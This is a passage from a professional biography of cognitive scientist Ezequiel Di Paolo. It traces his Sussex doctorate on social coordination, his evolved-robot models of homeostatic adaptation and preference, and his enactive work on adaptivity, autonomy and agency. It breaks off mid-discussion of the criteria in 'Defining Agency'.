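# Ezequiel Di Paolo: a professional biography

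## Training in Argentina and the doctorate at Sussex, to 1999

Ezequiel Di Paolo (born in Buenos Aires, 1970) is a cognitive scientist and one of the main developers of the enactive approach. This approach treats cognition as the activity by which a living body maintains itself and makes its surroundings meaningful, rather than as the processing of internal representations. He is a research professor at the University of the Basque Country, in a post funded by Ikerbasque, the Basque Foundation for Science. Before that he was a Reader at the University of Sussex, from 2000 to 2009 according to Ikerbasque's profile *Ezequiel Di Paolo*. He has also been editor-in-chief of the journal *Adaptive Behavior*.

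Di Paolo studied physics at the University of Buenos Aires and then took a master's degree at the Instituto Balseiro, a physics and engineering school in Bariloche. His research centre's profile, IAS-Research's *Ezequiel A. Di Paolo*, lists the master's degree without its subject. The author biography on The Portobello Bookshop's page for *Sensorimotor Life*, a book he co-wrote in 2017, says it was in nuclear engineering. He may also have worked at the Balseiro, but neither source names a post there or gives any dates. He was at Sussex by 1996, when he wrote a paper for a collection of graduate research there. In *An investigation into the evolution of communicative behaviors*, a research report from his student years, he thanks Argentina's research council and education ministry for their support, so Argentine public money probably paid for at least part of the doctorate.

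### COGS and Varela's book

Di Paolo joined the School of Cognitive and Computing Sciences, known as COGS. He described it to the doctoral student Mirko Prokop in Andrea Hiott's podcast episode *Autonomy, Autopoiesis & the Enactive Approach with philosopher Ezequiel Di Paolo*. Margaret Boden, a philosopher of artificial intelligence, was one of the founders. Psychologists, linguists, roboticists and AI researchers shared offices, and people enjoyed arguing across disciplines.

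He says he did not know the work of the Chilean biologist Francisco Varela until he started his doctorate. People at COGS talked about it, and the philosopher Michael Wheeler gave an introductory seminar called "Autopoiesis for the under fives". Di Paolo was by then already reading Varela and Varela's older colleague Humberto Maturana, and found the prose obscure. Persisting with it was, he says, "a bit of a bet". The Sussex library had Varela's *Principles of Biological Autonomy* (1979), but second-hand copies cost so much that he only ever owned a photocopy. (He and the philosopher Evan Thompson brought out a new edition in 2025.)

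Autopoiesis is Maturana and Varela's term for the organisation of a living cell, which continually produces itself and keeps itself distinct from its surroundings. The cell's chemical reactions produce, among other things, a membrane that would decay without them, and the membrane keeps the reactants from drifting apart so that the reactions can continue. Maturana and Varela call this circular pattern of production the cell's *organisation*, and the particular molecules that realise it at any moment its *structure*. The structure changes constantly as matter flows through the cell and as the cell grows, but it remains the same living cell as long as its organisation persists, and dies when that organisation is lost.

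Varela wanted to apply the idea of autopoiesis more widely, for example to the immune system. But when some psychotherapists noticed recurrent patterns in family relations and wanted to call the family an autopoietic system, he thought this imprecise and proposed autonomy as the more general concept. In his technical sense, any network of processes, not only a cell, is autonomous if it sustains itself by depending on its own results. This circularity is called operational closure. "Closure" is used here in its mathematical sense and does not mean that the system is sealed off; a cell that exchanged nothing with its surroundings would soon die. Di Paolo recalls that he could follow the mathematics in Varela's book but had no direct use for it. The generalisation from autopoiesis to autonomy struck him as new.

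One consequence of the theory recurs throughout his doctoral work. If a cell's next state depends on its own structure and present state, then a chemical from outside can trigger a change in the cell but cannot specify the change. In his student report, Di Paolo offers a rough analogy in which the organism is a system whose states follow from a set of differential equations. Contact with the surroundings disturbs some of the parameters, so the system takes a different path, but its own equations still determine that path. Sometimes the contact has a lasting effect, and the form of the equations changes too. Two organisms that keep changing each other in this way build up a shared history, which Maturana and Varela call structural coupling.

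The enactive approach came out of the same body of work, although the connection is not clear from its founding text, *The Embodied Mind* (1991), by Varela, Thompson and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch. The book addressed a cognitive science dominated by computer metaphors, and argued that cognition is dynamical, embodied and a matter of lived experience. Di Paolo told Prokop that he does not think it mentions autopoiesis at all. Varela made the link in separate papers during the 1990s, and the cell again illustrates it. Sugar is food only for a cell whose metabolism can use it. Its chemical properties are the same whatever is nearby, but its significance depends on a body that has to keep itself going. In this sense, an organism "brings forth" a world.

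Di Paolo also learned his methods, artificial life and evolutionary robotics, at Sussex. Artificial life is the study of living processes by building them in software, machines or chemistry. A researcher might, for instance, simulate molecules that form a cell membrane and look for the conditions under which it holds. Evolutionary robotics means designing robot controllers, and sometimes bodies, by repeated selection and variation instead of by hand. The researcher starts with a population of random controllers, scores each one on a task, copies the better ones with small random changes, and repeats this over many generations. Nobody decides beforehand how the robot should solve the task, so the solution can be surprising. Di Paolo's supervisor, Phil Husbands, worked in this field, as did Inman Harvey, who commented on the student report. Di Paolo later evolved controllers for robots, but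 in his doctorate he used simulated agents to study social behaviour.

### The thesis

Di Paolo completed his DPhil thesis, *On the evolutionary and behavioral dynamics of social coordination*, in 1999. Its second chapter, *Towards a biology of social behavior*, sets out the theory behind the models. He wants to be able to trace any description of social behaviour back to biology and dynamics. But he argues that biology, while it constrains what can happen socially, usually does not fully determine it, so social phenomena can have a logic of their own.

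The chapter turns on a distinction he takes from Varela. An operational explanation lists the components of a system and the lawlike relations between them that generate the phenomenon. A functional explanation is freer, because the observer may bring in context from outside the system. Both are legitimate, and for something as complex as human cognition functional explanation is unavoidable, but Di Paolo thinks that people slip from one to the other without noticing. DNA is his example. It is fair to say that DNA encodes heritable characteristics, given a long history of reliable replication. It is wrong, he holds, to say that DNA instructs the cell how to differentiate, because inside the cell DNA is one molecule among many and has no special status. (That last step seems stronger than his argument needs. One can reject talk of instructions and still think that DNA does something in the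 cell that other molecules do not.)

He finds the same mistake in how biologists define communication. E. O. Wilson had defined it as one organism altering the behaviour of another in a way adaptive to either or both. John Maynard Smith and David Harper required a signal to increase the fitness of the individual producing it, and to have evolved because of that effect. Di Paolo objects that such definitions build the explanation into the description. By contrast, biologists define wings as appendages for flying, and only then explain their presence by natural selection. He writes in the student report that if a group of animals killed themselves after a call from one of them, we would still want to describe the call as communication.

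Di Paolo also criticises the idea that signals carry information from a sender to a receiver. Claude Shannon's mathematical theory concerns the reliable transmission of signals, not their content, while the everyday notion of information depends on somebody's interpretation. Di Paolo quotes the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster, who pointed out that a library stores books and slides, which yield no information until someone looks at them. He replaces both ideas with Maturana and Varela's definition of communication as the coordination of behaviour that an observer can see between organisms whose histories of structural coupling have become intertwined. This very broad definition covers grooming, play and hunting in packs. Biologists had adopted the narrower definitions partly to exclude behaviour that is plainly not communicative, but Di Paolo counts the breadth as an advantage because a single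 scheme then covers both the familiar signals and the social behaviour that talk of information leaves out. He concedes that accounts of this kind tend to be more complex.

### Two agents that find each other by sound

His best-known model from this period applies the definition. He described it in full in *Behavioural coordination, structural congruence and entrainment*, published in *Adaptive Behavior* in 2000. Two simulated agents move about in an arena without landmarks. Each can produce and detect continuous, noisy sound, which they must use to find each other and then stay close together for as long as possible.

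This is difficult because the sound that reaches an agent may be its partner's or its own, and its controller must tell the two apart. Timing also matters, because an agent that makes sound constantly interferes with its own detection of its partner, while a silent one gives its partner nothing to follow. The controllers are small neural networks with feedback between their units, so their activity depends on the recent past as well as on present input. Artificial evolution sets the properties of these networks. The task is to get close and stay close, and does not include taking turns.

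Turn-taking still evolved. In the strategy that evolved most often, both agents signal rhythmically, and as they approach and move around each other, their rhythms lock in anti-phase, with one agent's signal rising as the other's falls. Coordinated movement accompanies this rhythm.

Di Paolo then experimented on the evolved agents to find out how this worked. When he disturbed the signalling, he found that an agent's sound affects its own movement as well as its partner's, so the behaviour is hard to divide into social and non-social parts. In a more telling test, he put a single agent in the arena with a sound beacon that reproduced the signal pattern of an agent in a successful interaction, and the single agent did not entrain with the beacon.

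An observer could fairly say that the sound informs each agent of where the other is. But the beacon also sounds from a definite place, with the same pattern, so its signal should contain just as much to decode. The difference is that the beacon does not respond to the agent. In a live pair, each agent perturbs the other's rhythm during a transient period, and the locked pattern comes out of this mutual adjustment. The failure with beacons is not trivial, since one-sided entrainment is possible, as when people clap along to recordings. However, the task paired each agent with a responsive partner, so the failure may reflect how these agents evolved more than how coordination works in general. The model does establish that a pattern which looks like an exchange of messages can arise without any message, and that studying either agent alone would not reveal its cause. After the model appeared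 in *Adaptive Behavior*, *The Dynamically Extended Mind* (2013) used the set-up again, in a minimal model of two acoustically coupled agents, to defend the claim that cognition can extend beyond the brain.

### Food, neighbours and kin

The other main model concerns evolution more than behaviour. Di Paolo set it out in the student report and published it in 1998. Its agents are spread out in space and meet over food, which yields energy when they coordinate their actions correctly. He began with evolutionary game theory, which looks for strategies that are stable once a population has adopted them, and extended it to follow the population's changes over time. For some costs and payoffs, both forms of the mathematics predicted that coordination would not evolve, but it did evolve in the computer simulation. This happened because the simulated agents formed clusters in space, and natural selection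 worked differently within these clusters than in an unstructured population.

In a variation on this game, Di Paolo gave both agents full information about the type of food in front of them, so neither had anything to communicate about it. To get all the energy, they had to take turns performing a sequence of four actions, such as A, B, C, D, with one agent doing A and C and the other B and D. The agents had no memory and the food stayed the same throughout, so an agent on its own could not have tracked which step it had reached. In a pair, each agent's visible behaviour prompted the other's next step. An agent that Di Paolo examined from one highly successful cluster completed 96.2 per cent of its interactions correctly. Each agent was in effect using its partner in place of the internal states it lacked. He called this a metaphor for the idea that cognition has its roots in social life,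 and admitted that a model without individual development could not take the idea much further.

The clusters also bear on kin selection, the theory that costly help can spread because those who receive it tend to share the helper's genes. W. D. Hamilton suggested in 1964 that this would happen wherever offspring stay near their parents, since neighbours are then relatives. Many spatial simulations meet that condition automatically, so relatedness may well matter in them, but Di Paolo thought its presence was not enough to show that kin selection caused the cooperation. He made the objection in a 1999 conference paper, *A little more than kind and less than kin*, whose subtitle calls this use of kin selection "unwarranted". In the student report he had already explained coordination by the interplay of selection and spatial structure, and refused to treat either as the single cause.

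### Simulations as opaque thought experiments

All of these results come from computer programs, and Di Paolo worried early about what such programs can prove. One of his 1996 papers is titled "Some false starts in the construction of a research methodology for Artificial Life". Two other Sussex doctoral students had similar concerns. Seth Bullock's thesis, *Evolutionary Simulation Models* (1997), covered the character of these models and their application to animal signalling. Jason Noble wrote in his thesis, *The Evolution of Animal Communication Systems* (1998), that Bullock and Di Paolo had probably had the greatest immediate influence on his work.

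The three of them set out their position in *Simulation models as opaque thought experiments*, published in 2000. They start from two apparently opposed views of a simulation, as a realistic replica of some part of nature and as a thought experiment run on a computer. They side more with the second view, but distinguish simulations from armchair thought experiments, in which a reader can usually see why the conclusion follows from the premises. A simulation's conclusion follows just as strictly, because the program does only what its rules dictate, but nobody can see why by reading the rules. This makes the simulation opaque, so the researcher has to investigate it much as one would a natural system before it explains anything.

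The beacon test is a good example of what they had in mind. Watching two agents take turns shows little more than that turn-taking can evolve, but replacing one of them with a beacon begins to show why. Even then, the result is about the model, since a simulation adds no observations of real animals. It can still show that a condition thought to be necessary is not, or point to a neglected factor, as the food game did with space.

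Philosophers of science have since written a great deal about opacity. Beisbart (2021) traces their preoccupation to Paul Humphreys, and lists the paper by Di Paolo, Noble and Bullock among earlier works that noted the problem. Modellers also continued the argument. In September 2001 Bullock, Di Paolo and colleagues organised a workshop in Prague on how neighbouring disciplines see artificial life, where discussion kept returning to whether the field was a science and, if so, what kind.

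## Evolved robots at Sussex, 2000 to 2009

Ikerbasque dates Di Paolo's Sussex readership from 2000, a year after his doctorate. A Reader ranks just below a professor in Britain, so he probably began in a more junior post and the dates cover both. His title was Reader in Evolutionary and Adaptive Systems. According to IAS-Research, he also co-directed the master's programme of that name and belonged to the Centre for Computational Neuroscience and Robotics (CCNR) and to COGS. By 2007, COGS stood for the Centre for Research in Cognitive Science.

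Some of his teaching survives in lecture slides. *A framework for adaptive behaviour* (Di Paolo, 2006) introduced students on the Adaptive Systems course to W. Ross Ashby, a British pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines. Students had to read a 1947 paper by Ashby, both as a historical document and for its relevance today, and bring five questions or comments to the seminar. Di Paolo had his own reason to care about its relevance, because his main robot experiment of the period rests on Ashby's theory.

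### Ultrastability

Ashby wanted to know how the brain, if it is a mechanism, can produce adaptive behaviour. He treated the organism as a machine without purposes, so he had to explain why it appears purposeful. He started from what he called essential variables, such as body temperature and blood sugar, which must stay within limits for the organism to survive. He defined behaviour as adaptive if it helps keep these variables within their limits.

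Ashby called a system ultrastable if it adapts through two feedback loops. In the first, the organism acts on its surroundings through its muscles, and they act on it through its senses. The second operates only when an essential variable leaves its limits. It keeps changing the parameters that govern the organism's behaviour until a new way of behaving brings the variable back within its limits, and the new behaviour then remains. Ashby built the homeostat, an electromagnetic device of four connected units, to demonstrate ultrastability.

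The second loop works without information about what has gone wrong, and it may not succeed. Di Paolo's slides say that the whole system will have adapted if it finds a new equilibrium, with the "if" in capitals. Di Paolo, who had an ultrastable robot of his own, told the students that few people had followed up Ashby's ideas in practice and that there were not many such robots.

### A robot with its eyes swapped

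People who wear goggles that swap left and right at first reach and turn the wrong way, but after days or weeks many can move about normally again. The psychologist J. G. Taylor had applied Ashby's framework to psychology in the 1960s, and Di Paolo credits Taylor's ideas for his own robot experiment, which he presented at a conference in Paris in 2000. *Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions* describes a simple simulated robot whose task was phototaxis, or moving towards light. Lights appeared one after another, and the robot had to approach each one.

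The robot's controller was a small neural network with feedback, like those of the agents that found each other by sound. Iizuka and Di Paolo (2007), in *Toward Spinozist Robotics*, specify a later version in full. Hiroyuki Iizuka, who worked both at Sussex and at Future University-Hakodate in Japan, was Di Paolo's main partner in developing the model. Their robot has a round body with a motor on either side, and a controller of ten neurons, each connected to all the others. The state of neuron i changes according to the equation

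τᵢ dyᵢ/dt = −yᵢ + Σⱼ wⱼᵢ zⱼ + Iᵢ

Here yᵢ is the neuron's internal state, comparable to the voltage of a real nerve cell, and dyᵢ/dt is its rate of change. The time constant τᵢ (between 0.4 and 4) determines how sluggishly the neuron responds. The weight wⱼᵢ (between −8 and 8) is the strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i, and a negative weight makes the connection inhibitory. Iᵢ is the input from a light sensor, which only the sensory neurons receive. The remaining symbol, zⱼ, is the firing rate of neuron j, a number between 0 and 1 given by

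zⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(yⱼ + bⱼ))

where the bias bⱼ (between −3 and 3) determines how readily the neuron fires. The term −yᵢ pulls each neuron back towards rest, while the sum adds up what the other neurons contribute.

In most evolved robots of this type the weights stay fixed during the robot's life. Di Paolo let them change, but only for a neuron whose firing rate had left a set range. The 2000 model used a different form of the rule, and the 2007 version is the simplest:

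Δwⱼᵢ = ηⱼᵢ zⱼ p(zᵢ)

Δwⱼᵢ is the change in the weight per unit of time, and ηⱼᵢ is a learning rate between 0 and 0.9. The function p depends on the firing rate of the receiving neuron. When that rate is within the range, p is zero and the neuron's incoming connections don't change. When the rate is too low, p is positive and the connections strengthen. When it is too high, p is negative and they weaken. The firing rates correspond to Ashby's essential variables. Di Paolo uses "homeostasis" to mean keeping them within the range, and the changes in the connections are the second feedback loop.

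Artificial evolution then selected robots both for reaching the lights and for keeping their neurons within range. The robots had normal vision until evolution was finished, when Di Paolo swapped their left and right sensors, so that a robot that tried to turn towards a light turned away from it. The robots could no longer find lights, and in most cases their neurons also left their range, which triggered changes in the connections. The robots performed badly for a long time but eventually approached lights again. They also recovered from drastic changes to the strength of their motors and sensors.

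These robots had only a rule for restoring stable neural activity. Their ancestors had not been selected for coping with swapped sensors, and the robots received no signal when they got further from the light. But because evolution had linked stable activity to successful light-seeking, robots searching for stability tended to end up seeking the light. The Nuffield Foundation, a British charity, funded further work on the idea from March 2001 to February 2003.

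### When stability and behaviour come apart

The rule for changing connections does not refer to light, however, so a robot can settle into a stable state in which it does the wrong thing. Di Paolo wrote in 2000 that the model left several questions unsolved. He later wrote with Iizuka that the rule, in restoring stability, would "very likely, though not necessarily" restore the behaviour too. In *How (Not) to Model Autonomous Behaviour* (2007), a paper mainly about autonomy, Di Paolo and Iizuka say that only some of the evolved agents show this link between stability and behaviour.

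It can fail in two ways. The neurons may stay within range even though the robot has stopped finding lights, so the connections don't change. The phrase "in most cases" in the account of the 2000 experiment suggests that this did happen. Or the neurons may leave their range, but some useless behaviour, such as driving in circles, brings them back and the connections stop changing. Selection had rewarded robots for staying stable when they succeeded, but not for becoming unstable when they failed, which they need to do to recover.

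Iizuka and Di Paolo's *Toward Spinozist Robotics* is about preference and does not address this directly, but its model requires a tighter link between internal state and behaviour than the 2000 model did. The title alludes to Spinoza's doctrine that each thing strives to persevere in its being. The robot can approach two types of light, A and B. Each internal neuron has two stable ranges of firing rate, 0.15 to 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.85, with one range assigned to A and the other to B. During evolution, the robots faced either a single light or one of each type. When there were two, one blinked and the robots had to go to the steady one. Their score was the product of two terms, one for reaching the right light and one for having the neurons in the range assigned to it.

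A robot that does both is hard to obtain, and Iizuka and Di Paolo analysed a single successful one. They showed it a hundred pairs of lights, both steady, so that nothing in the environment favoured either. It went to the same type for many trials in a row and switched only four times. When they froze its connections after the 20th or the 50th pair, it never switched, which suggests that the plasticity rule caused the switches.

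They also removed light A while the robot was on its way there, leaving B where it was. Evolution had rewarded the robots for approaching any light that appeared alone, yet for most timings this robot did not go to B. It could sense a light at that distance, because it found an A light put in the same spot. Iizuka and Di Paolo take this as very strong evidence that something within the agent sustained the preference. Judged by the original task, though, the robot failed, since it ignored the only light present. The stability that makes a preference last can also keep an agent behaving in a way that no longer works. The link was also imperfect because one or two internal neurons sometimes stayed in the range for A while the robot approached B.

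Iizuka and Di Paolo (2008) addressed this problem directly in *Extended Homeostatic Adaptation*. They selected robots whose neurons stayed in range during the task and left it in other circumstances, such as when the robot lost the light. A network that receives no input normally settles into a steady state, and if that state is within range, the robot is stuck. The new method made the connections change when sensory input was absent. When the robot's body was altered in ways it had not encountered before, these networks did much better than networks selected only for staying in range during the task.

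This repairs the link by having the experimenter specify both halves of it. That is acceptable for designing robots but less satisfying as a model of living things, because the experimenter still decides what counts as stable. Iizuka and Di Paolo concede that they placed the two ranges arbitrarily, apart from keeping them symmetrical. In 2006, Di Paolo had put a related problem to his students, asking how a variable can be essential if the organism survives when it goes out of bounds. Ashby's framework has no good answer, and researchers using simulated robots, which cannot die, have little need to find one. Di Paolo returned to the inversion model in *Robotics Inspired in the Organism* (2010), now approaching it from a theory of autonomy and agency.

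Others have continued the work. *Applying homeostatic neural controller to multi-legged robot and adaptivity to novel disruptions* (2015) extended the controller from wheeled robots to one with several legs. Neuroscientists face a version of the same problem, since real neurons also adjust themselves to keep their average activity moderate. Stolting and Beer (2025), in *When Can Activity-Dependent Homeostatic Plasticity Maintain Circuit-Level Dynamic Properties*, point out that a circuit that produces behaviour often has to meet stricter requirements than a reasonable level of activity. Researchers are still studying when keeping activity moderate also ensures that the circuit meets those requirements.

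### What evolved robots are good for

Simulated robots that follow lights are far from human perception, so Sussex roboticists had to explain why they mattered to the study of the mind. In *Evolution and the Origins of the Rational*, Harvey says that he and his colleagues investigate fundamental ideas about cognition by creating working artifacts. The fullest statement of the case is *Evolutionary Robotics* (2005), a survey he wrote with Di Paolo and three others. It presents the method as a way to build minimal models of cognition, meaning the simplest systems that do something of interest, with "minimal (or controllable) prejudices" about how they do it. A person who designs a robot by hand tends to include the parts that a theory calls for, such as a memory store or a planning module, whereas artificial evolution may produce a system without them. The evolved system also has to work as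 a whole, with its sensors, controller and body in constant contact with the surroundings. Harvey and colleagues think that other disciplines often leave this contact out or model it poorly. One of their three example studies is on homeostatic adaptation.

The best results of this kind refute an assumption. Di Paolo and Iizuka call artificial evolution a powerful tool "to debunk myths", and give an example from Elio Tuci, Matt Quinn and Harvey. A robot has to find a goal that it cannot see from a distance. A light in the arena is next to the goal in half of the cases and far from it in the other half. A robot that goes to the light first can find out which case it is in and use this on later trials. An earlier study had divided the controller into separate modules to solve a one-dimensional version of the task. Tuci and colleagues suspected that the modules were unnecessary, and evolved a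 single network that solved a two-dimensional version. The network's connections never changed, so the result also refuted the common assumption that learning requires changes in connections. One working robot is enough to refute such a claim, so a study of a single agent can be worth publishing.

The same example also shows how much the experimenter still contributes. When the score counted only visits to the goal, no learning evolved. The robots settled on a fixed habit, such as always going left, and were right half the time. Averaged over all trials, the light's position bore no relation to the goal's, so the safest policy was to ignore it. Tuci and colleagues had to give extra points for approaching the light in the early generations. Once the robots were in the habit of going there, they could evolve to make use of the light, and the bonus could be removed. Di Paolo and Iizuka conclude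 that more sophisticated behaviour may demand more intervention from the designer, and that artificial evolution is no magic box. "Controllable" is therefore the more defensible half of the claim about prejudices, because the experimenter's assumptions move into the scoring, where other people can inspect them and try alternatives.

### Colleagues, students and airports

Phil Husbands, who had supervised Di Paolo's doctorate, became a colleague. They worked with Patricia Vargas on GasNets, networks whose neurons also influence one another through simulated diffusing gases. In 2014 the three of them and Harvey edited the collection *Horizons for Evolutionary Robotics*. Harvey and Di Paolo also worked with Eric Vaughan on evolving a controller for a two-legged walking robot.

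Many of the other Sussex papers have a junior co-author, though IAS-Research does not record which of them Di Paolo supervised. Ian Macinnes evolved robot shapes that could be built from cheap, reusable modules, and Thomas Buhrmann, later a co-author of *Sensorimotor Life*, evolved a visually guided robot arm. Robert Vickerstaff evolved neural models of path integration, an animal's ability to keep track of the way home from its own movements, and published them in the *Journal of Experimental Biology* in 2005. Rachel Wood studied the "A not B" error, in which infants who have repeatedly found a toy in one place keep searching there after watching someone hide it in another. Eduardo Izquierdo and Di Paolo asked whether an embodied system is ever purely reactive. Marieke Rohde modelled how people adapt to delays in their senses, and she, Iizuka and Tom Froese also worked with Di Paolo on models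 of social interaction.

Di Paolo also worked on learning outside the homeostatic models. In *Evolving spike-timing-dependent plasticity for single-trial learning in robots* (2003), he evolved robots that normally approach light but have to learn, from one brief unpleasant sound, to avoid it. Their connections change according to the order in which two neurons fire, to within thousandths of a second. He then worked with Suzuki and Floreano, two researchers in Lausanne, on a robot counterpart to a 1963 experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein. Held and Hein had raised kittens in pairs, in which one walked about while the other was carried along and saw much the same things. Only the kittens that walked developed normal visual control of their movements. In *The Contribution of Active Body Movement to Visual Development in Evolutionary Robots*, Suzuki, Floreano and Di Paolo let a robot's visual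 system develop during either active or passive movement and found, in line with the animal work, that its development depended on which kind of movement it had.

Di Paolo also did engineering work in these years that had no direct bearing on the mind. From April 2005 to January 2009 he led a project called Spatially-Embedded Complex Systems Engineering, funded by EPSRC, Britain's research council for engineering and the physical sciences. The parts of a spatially embedded network have positions, and the distance between them affects which ones connect. He published on such networks with Lionel Barnett and his old collaborator Seth Bullock. With Xiao-Bing Hu he applied artificial evolution to air traffic, evolving schedules instead of robot controllers. Their algorithms put arriving aircraft in order, assigned them to gates and managed capacity across several airports. The two were still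 publishing together on air traffic control in 2016.

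## From robot models to a theory of agency, 2003 to 2010

In a 2003 book chapter, "Organismically-inspired robotics", and its later version, *Robotics Inspired in the Organism*, Di Paolo argued that a robot's concerns are really its designer's. Many roboticists by then held that intelligence needs a body in constant contact with its surroundings, and his own experiments supported this view. But a robot can have such a body and still have nothing to gain or lose by reaching the light. His simulated robot would have gone on existing exactly as before even if its neurons had never returned to their range after he swapped its eyes.

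The argument owes most to Hans Jonas (1903–1993), a German-born philosopher who looked for the origins of mind in metabolism. A stone remains the same stone because its matter stays put, but an organism constantly replaces its matter and dies if the exchange stops. It is therefore free of any particular matter but always in need of more, a condition Jonas called needful freedom. He used this idea against the cyberneticians, who had explained purpose as feedback that steers a machine towards a target. A feedback machine exists even when it is switched off, whereas an animal has to keep going to exist.

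Jonas also thought that, because Darwin had shown humans to be continuous with other creatures, other living things can have concerns if humans do. He saw no place for concern to begin except with life itself. This last step is the least secure, since common descent is equally compatible with concern beginning later, for instance with nervous systems. Defending it requires explaining what a single cell does that makes some conditions better or worse for the cell itself.

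In his later version of the chapter, Di Paolo asks whether habits might be self-sustaining identities of a higher kind, rather than concluding that roboticists must begin by building cells. People make a footpath by walking, and the path then guides where they walk. Similarly, a habit might persist because exercising it maintains the bodily and neural conditions for exercising it again. A robot with such habits would have something of its own to preserve.

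### Adaptivity

Shortly before, Varela and the biologist Andreas Weber had tried to give Jonas's idea a scientific basis. They argued that a cell, just by producing itself, acquires a perspective from which things have significance. In *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* (2005), Di Paolo accepted their aim but found a gap in their argument.

Autopoiesis alone doesn't explain how things can go better or worse for a living system, because it is all-or-nothing. A system either has the organisation of a living cell or lacks it. A well-fed cell and a cell that is running out of sugar and an hour from death are equally autopoietic. An observer can predict that the second cell is in trouble, but nothing in the definition makes this a problem for the cell itself. Once its organisation has broken down, there is no longer a cell for which anything could be bad. The ability to survive disturbances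 doesn't fill this gap, because a cell could survive many of them without ever treating a dangerous one differently from a harmless one.

Di Paolo filled the gap with adaptivity. The states in which a cell can stay alive can be pictured as a region with a boundary. At any moment the cell's state is moving towards the boundary or away from it. A system is adaptive if, at least in some circumstances and when it is close enough to the boundary, it responds differently to these two tendencies and slows or reverses the dangerous one before reaching the boundary. Ashby's second feedback loop, by contrast, starts only after an essential variable has left its limits.

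Adaptivity supplies the missing norm because it makes differences of degree matter to the system while it is still alive. Di Paolo argues that sense-making, an agent's activity of relating to its surroundings according to what matters for its own continuation, requires both a self-sustaining identity and adaptivity. Because sense-making takes time, an act has a beginning and an end, which self-production alone lacks. It starts when the system registers a negative tendency and ends when the tendency has been reversed and the response switches off.

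A bacterium in a sugar gradient shows the difference. *Escherichia coli* swims in roughly straight runs, interrupted by tumbles that point it in a new direction. When the sugar concentration rises along its path, it tumbles less often, so on average it moves up the gradient. It cannot sense its own position, only stimulation that gets stronger or weaker depending on what its flagella are doing. Autopoiesis explains why sugar is food for this cell, but not why one spot should be worse than another if the cell can survive in both. For an adaptive bacterium, a falling concentration is a change for the worse, and swimming the other way is the right response.

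The example works best for bacteria whose metabolism helps control their swimming. In the 1960s the biochemist Julius Adler found that *E. coli* also swims towards chemicals that resemble sugars but that it cannot digest, so its receptors can evidently drive the flagella whatever the state of its metabolism. In that case natural selection, rather than the metabolism itself, has linked the behaviour to survival, much as artificial evolution linked stable neurons to light-seeking in the robot. Di Paolo, Matthew Egbert and Xabier Barandiaran responded with *A minimal model of metabolism-based chemotaxis* (2010), which simulates a protocell whose metabolism controls its swimming. They showed that even a very simple metabolism can guide a cell in this way, and pointed to recent evidence that some bacteria do something similar.

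Adaptivity also changed how the enactive approach related to its source, autopoietic theory. Some critics call the approach "autopoietic enactivism", a label that Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) consider potentially misleading, since the main developments were extensions of the original theory, "perhaps even departures" from it. In an extended abstract on enactive normativity, Barrett grants that adaptivity clarifies the link between self-making and sense-making, but asks whether it gives organisms genuine purposes or only better explains why they seem to have them. He also doubts that a purely proscriptive norm, which only rules things out, is enough. His doubt is reasonable, because a cell has a boundary of survival to avoid, but much of what animals do, such as play, has no obvious boundary of this kind.

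### A robot that gives itself instructions

Barrett's question about real and apparent purposes applies even more strongly to robots, the case that *How (Not) to Model Autonomous Behaviour* discusses. Di Paolo and Iizuka distinguish a model of autonomy from an instance of it, which has to be autonomous itself. A model can leave out most of what matters about autonomy and still be useful, because it can expose a mistake in how people think about the subject.

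Their definition of autonomy adds to Varela's operational closure the condition that the processes in the network must be precarious, meaning that each would run down if the network that sustains it stopped. This excludes a machine whose parts depend on one another only while it is working, because the parts remain when it is unplugged. The reactions in a cell meet the condition because they cannot continue for long outside the cell.

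The model in the "how not to" half of the paper starts from a common intuition, that an autonomous agent sets its own goals. Di Paolo and Iizuka evolved an agent that moves left and right beneath falling objects. When an external signal is 0, the agent catches circles and avoids diamonds, and when the signal is 1, it does the opposite. The best agents succeeded more than 85 per cent of the time. Di Paolo and Iizuka then replaced the external signal with a two-neuron circuit inside the agent. The circuit oscillates when the agent sees nothing and settles at a high or low value when an object appears, depending on where it is in its cycle. The agent now sometimes catches a circle and sometimes avoids one, and an observer might call it capricious.

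The agent seems to choose its own goals, based on both its internal state and what it encounters. Yet the circuit that issues these goals could just as well operate the agent by remote control from another room. Putting the circuit inside the body only replaces a human operator with a module that does the same job. Di Paolo and Iizuka conclude that "autonomy is not a function". They argue that it depends on how a system is organised, and that adding a component that issues goals will not produce it.

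Their better model is the robot with a preference between two kinds of light, although no part of the robot stands for that preference. They tested how firmly it was committed to its choice by restarting it from the same internal state with the lights in many positions. At some points in its history, it went to the same kind of light almost wherever they put it, even when the other kind was directly ahead. At other points, its choice depended on where the lights were. Di Paolo and Iizuka compare this to everyday life, in which people alternate between absorption in a task and moments of openness, when a car horn outside can lead someone to look up, notice the garden and decide to work in it. They think autonomy should not be measured by how much of the behaviour comes from inside, since internal and external factors shape all of it, and the agent's sensitivity to variations in those factors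 changes over time.

They do not claim that this robot is autonomous. Its body, sensors and wiring are stable rather than precarious, and its neural stability is connected to light only through its evolutionary history. Hunger, by contrast, is connected to food through the metabolism that food maintains. The model can show that goals may change without a goal-setting module, but it cannot show that the goals matter to the robot.

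### Three conditions for agency

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde turned these ideas into criteria for agency. Barandiaran, a philosopher, was then at Sussex, and Rohde had moved to a Max Planck Institute in Tübingen. They were dissatisfied with existing definitions because these used words like "acting", which already presuppose an agent. For example, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving through sensors and acting through effectors. *Defining Agency* instead proposes three conditions, each necessary and together sufficient.

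*Individuality* means that the system itself must determine what belongs to it. A desk, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because someone groups them. If every individual needed an observer to pick it out, that observer would need another, and so on. A living cell avoids this regress by continually producing its own boundary.

*Interactional asymmetry* means that the system must be an active source of what happens between it and its surroundings. Energy is a poor measure of this, since a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work. Statistical measures of influence have trouble too, because a person diving off a cliff and a person falling off one move in nearly the same way after the first split second. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore look for control over the conditions of the interaction:

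dS/dt = F(S, E; Q)

dE/dt = G(S, E; Q)

Δp = H(S), during an interval T, where p is part of Q

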